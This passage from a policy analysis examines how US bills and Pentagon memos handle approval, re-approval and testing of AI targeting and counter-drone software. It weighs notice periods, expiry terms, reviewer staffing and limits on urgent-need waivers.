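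The definition does not mention data or prompts. An engineer who retrained a model on new images could claim that the algorithm was the same and only the numbers inside it had changed. Someone who rewrote a prompt could make a similar claim. Congress could prevent both arguments if it defined a change by its effect on the program's output.

S. 4113 rightly compares a changed system with the one the Secretary allowed, not with the previous version. If each of 12 monthly updates altered a program's advice in 3 cases out of 100, no single update would look substantial. But by the end of the year, the program's advice could differ from that of the version the Secretary allowed in up to 36 cases out of 100.

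The third option is to let approval expire after a fixed term, such as the three years set in parts of S. 4656 and in the Coons–Reed bill. Requiring renewal catches slow drift and unreported changes.

One provision of S. 4656 comes close to a rule on changes to weapons. When the Secretary certifies an autonomous weapon that fits one of the bill's exceptions, he must list any substantial modification since an earlier certification. The drafters evidently expected some weapons to be certified more than once. However, the bill requires certification only before "fielding a system", so the department could argue that a weapon already in the field does not need another certification.

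### How much of a year the notices would take

Suppose a supplier updates a targeting program every 30 days and one update in four is substantial. The 15-day notice in S. 4656 now covers only the first deployment in a category, but suppose Congress extended it to every new approval.

| Trigger | Notices | Waiting time in a year | Updates between approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | 12 a year | 180 days (49 per cent) | None |
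| Substantial change | 3 a year | 45 days (12 per cent) | About 3 minor ones |
| Expiry after one year | 1 a year | 15 days (4 per cent), or none if the department sends the notice early | About 12 |
| Expiry after three years | 1 every three years | 5 days on average, or none if sent early | About 36 |

During those 180 days, forces could keep using the previous version of the program, but they would go without the benefit of the update. If the supplier updated the program every week, the waits would overlap, and forces would always be about 26 versions behind.

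The delay does the most harm when an update fixes a dangerous fault, such as a tendency to mistake ambulances for military trucks. Engineers should be able to install the fix at once and report it afterwards. They should also keep the approved version ready to restore in case the fix causes a new fault.

For targeting software, the best rule is probably that approval expires after one year or after any substantial change, with tests determining which changes are substantial. The approving official could approve a set of test cases and a maximum error rate, and testers could run every update against those cases before it went into use. An update that stayed within the limit could go into use the same day. One that exceeded it, or that commanders wanted for a new mission, would go back to the official. Cyber commanders already work in a similar way, choosing operations within limits that the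 White House has approved.

The test set has to be large enough to distinguish between programs with similar error rates. A program with a true error rate of 5 per cent will, by chance, make eight or more errors in 100 cases about one time in eight, so a test of that size can't reliably distinguish it from one with a rate of 8 per cent. In 1,000 cases, the 5 per cent program would almost never make 80 or more errors. The supplier should not see the cases, or its engineers could tune the program to pass them.

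### Hegseth's counter-drone memo

The Pentagon's answer to slow approval is a five-page memo on counter-drone weapons and sensors, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. On 20 January, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) had already warned him and the heads of the armed services about gaps in protecting American sites. Unauthorised drones have since continued to fly over bases, reportedly sometimes in coordinated swarms.

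*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo requires reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, collects the test data, safety assessments and approved precautions that reviewers need. The department's announcement, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, says the memo does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons or authorise anyone to break the law.

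Its main methods would affect scrutiny differently if the Pentagon also applied them to targeting software.

A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This saves time and loses little, since a second team would mostly repeat the first team's tests. But according to ExecutiveGov, the memo also requires reviewers to use existing documents when another service or agency has cleared only a component or a single precaution. A camera and a gun may each work well, but their separate approvals do not show whether the software connecting them will aim the gun at the right object.

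Officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate "low or manageable risk", so that operators can use a system while others finish the paperwork. Requiring some testing is a useful safeguard, but an interim approval without an end date can become permanent, because a unit that already has the system has little reason to get the remaining documents completed.

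Lawyers should generally finish their legal review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Starting the clock only then is sensible because it gives the developer a reason to send a complete file. But 10 days may be too few to review a program that helps choose people to kill, even if it is plenty for a radio jammer.

If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Silence does not count as approval, so the request must still be reviewed. A reviewer who needs more time can ask for it, but has to explain why to someone senior.

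An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. The supplier can use the explanation to fix the problem. Neither account of the memo describes a similar duty for an official who approves a request. A doubtful reviewer can therefore approve a request with less effort than it takes to refuse one, and a refusal goes to a task force whose job is to remove delays. Requiring a signed explanation for both decisions would correct this imbalance.

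A corrected copy dated 5 November increased the pressure on reviewers. According to Vincent, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. They do not appear to have a similar duty to record hasty approvals as a risk.

The new copy also removed a line saying that a deputy general counsel would help coordinate a "fielding review", and it routes completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The change may only correct references to a post that the memo should not have mentioned, which is roughly the explanation given in a footnote. But it makes it less clear which lawyer outside the task force would examine a weapon before a unit received it.

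Counter-drone weapons are fairly easy to approve quickly, since most of them defend a known place and target equipment rather than people. The main dangers are to nearby aircraft, radio signals and people under falling debris, and engineers can estimate these in advance. Software that recommends buildings to bomb puts more lives at risk and depends more on local intelligence, so a reviewer has less reason to rely on tests done elsewhere.

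### Too few reviewers

Short deadlines work only if enough people are available to meet them. The Arms Control Association reported a two-thirds cut to the Pentagon's operational testing office, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for that cut.

To see what such a cut could mean, suppose 30 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects were high-consequence, and each approval took one person eight weeks. Someone who works 46 weeks a year could complete nearly six reviews in that year.

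- If every monthly update needed approval, the 30 projects would produce 360 reviews a year and keep 63 people busy.
- If each project had three substantial changes a year, the office would need 16 people for 90 reviews.
- If each approval simply expired after a year, six people could handle the 30 renewals.

An office with 24 reviewers could therefore manage the 90 substantial changes. If it lost two thirds of its reviewers, the remaining eight could complete 46 reviews a year, about half the number needed. The backlog would grow every month, and officials would have to shorten the reviews, delay the updates or bypass the process. Automated tests would help, but people would still have to write the test cases and investigate failures.

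The review workload is likely to rise. The Pentagon requested nearly $74 billion for all drone and counter-drone work in FY2027, according to Inside Government Contracts. But the number of reviews depends more on the variety of drones than on spending, because 10,000 identical drones may need only one approval. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, by CSIS's count, and the depleted office of eight people would need almost nine years to review each type once.

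On 30 September Hegseth began Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review reports that the organisation leading the project will try a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. On 1 October the acting secretary of the army, Adam Telle, ordered his service to speed up work on six kinds of autonomous system for use by FY2028. They include artillery and other long-range fires, combat vehicles, and machines that find targets. They also include supply boats, which may need little or no weapons review.

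The president can create the command himself and inform Congress up to 60 days later, although the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. Vincent reported that the project's leaders plan to talk to Congress by 31 December 2026 about the powers they want for the command. Members could use those talks to ask who will test its weapons.

Section 917 of the Senate committee's FY2027 NDAA text, which is not law, would give a proposed Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command its own operational test authority. This would put testers close to the people who use the weapons and could make trials faster and more realistic. But those testers would work for the commander who wants the weapons in service. If Congress accepts section 917, it will have a stronger reason to protect the independent testing office from the proposed cut.

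The January strategy gives managers another reason to hurry. It requires measures of "deployment velocity" for the department's leading AI projects and monthly reports to the Deputy Secretary. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to missions. A system that officers use heavily could score well even if they rarely catch its mistakes. The department could report errors found after deployment alongside the speed figures, so that a manager who skipped a test would eventually see the consequences.

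Better records may be hard to obtain at first. In the Government Accountability Office's October review, officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor the system. Those projects may have nobody to report that an update had made the system worse.

CSIS favours faster adoption but also wants the military to analyse every mission and measure where autonomous systems fail. It recommends starting in exercises. S. 4656 lets units experiment in a controlled environment without approval or notice, so the department could already have much of the evidence reviewers need by the time a commander asked for the program in a war.

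### When every request is urgent

An approval rule probably needs an exception for urgent need. If missiles are hitting a base and an untested update might stop them, waiting for complete paperwork could be more dangerous than using the update. It is difficult to limit the exception to such cases.

Suppose ordinary approval takes six weeks and the exception takes one day. During a war, nearly every unit can truthfully say that six weeks is too long. Staff who use the exception stop preparing the file for ordinary approval, so they have no tests or legal review to submit for the next update. They then need the exception again, partly because they used it last time. Emergency arms sales to the Middle East became common in much the same way in 2026.

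Even without a declared emergency, an official who followed Hegseth's instructions literally could find urgent need at any time. In the January memo, which he signed seven weeks before the war with Iran began, he told officials to treat risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes his instruction that the chief digital and AI officer act as a "wartime" one.

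The same Department of War memo creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memo does not limit the board to emergencies, set an end date for its waivers or require it to tell Congress. If the board waived a testing rule outside Directive 3000.09, the existing duty to report waivers of senior review would not apply. The board could not waive an approval requirement that Congress had written into law, which is a good practical argument for a statute.

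An expiry date is the most dependable way to keep an exception narrow because it takes effect even if officials do nothing. The waiver in S. 4113 would expire after one year, but the bill does not clearly rule out repeated renewals, and one year is long enough for 12 monthly software updates. For targeting software, an emergency approval could let the department postpone tests and reviews for 30 days, then end if the department had not completed them.

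Thirty days of combat would also produce evidence that a test range cannot. Officials deciding on a renewal could see how many recommendations officers rejected, how many strikes hit something unexpected, and whether the program got worse after an update. A commander will not want to give up a weapon during a battle, so the law might allow one 30-day extension if the Secretary gave written reasons.

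Another limit is to require the Secretary to sign each waiver personally, as S. 4113 would. The Secretary has time to consider only a few systems properly, which should discourage casual requests. The limit is weaker if he wants speed and signs batches of waivers prepared by his staff. Requiring his signature also causes delay when he is travelling, so it suits the first use of a dangerous system better than routine software repairs.

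A published count would show whether the urgent exception had become the usual route. If the department deployed 40 high-consequence applications in a year and 34 went through the exception, the public would learn that 85 per cent had avoided the ordinary process. Publishing those two numbers would reveal almost nothing to an enemy about any single application. Both are needed, because 34 could be a small share of a much larger total. The department should also publish how many of the 34 later passed a full review, how many failed, and how many were still in use without having had a full review.
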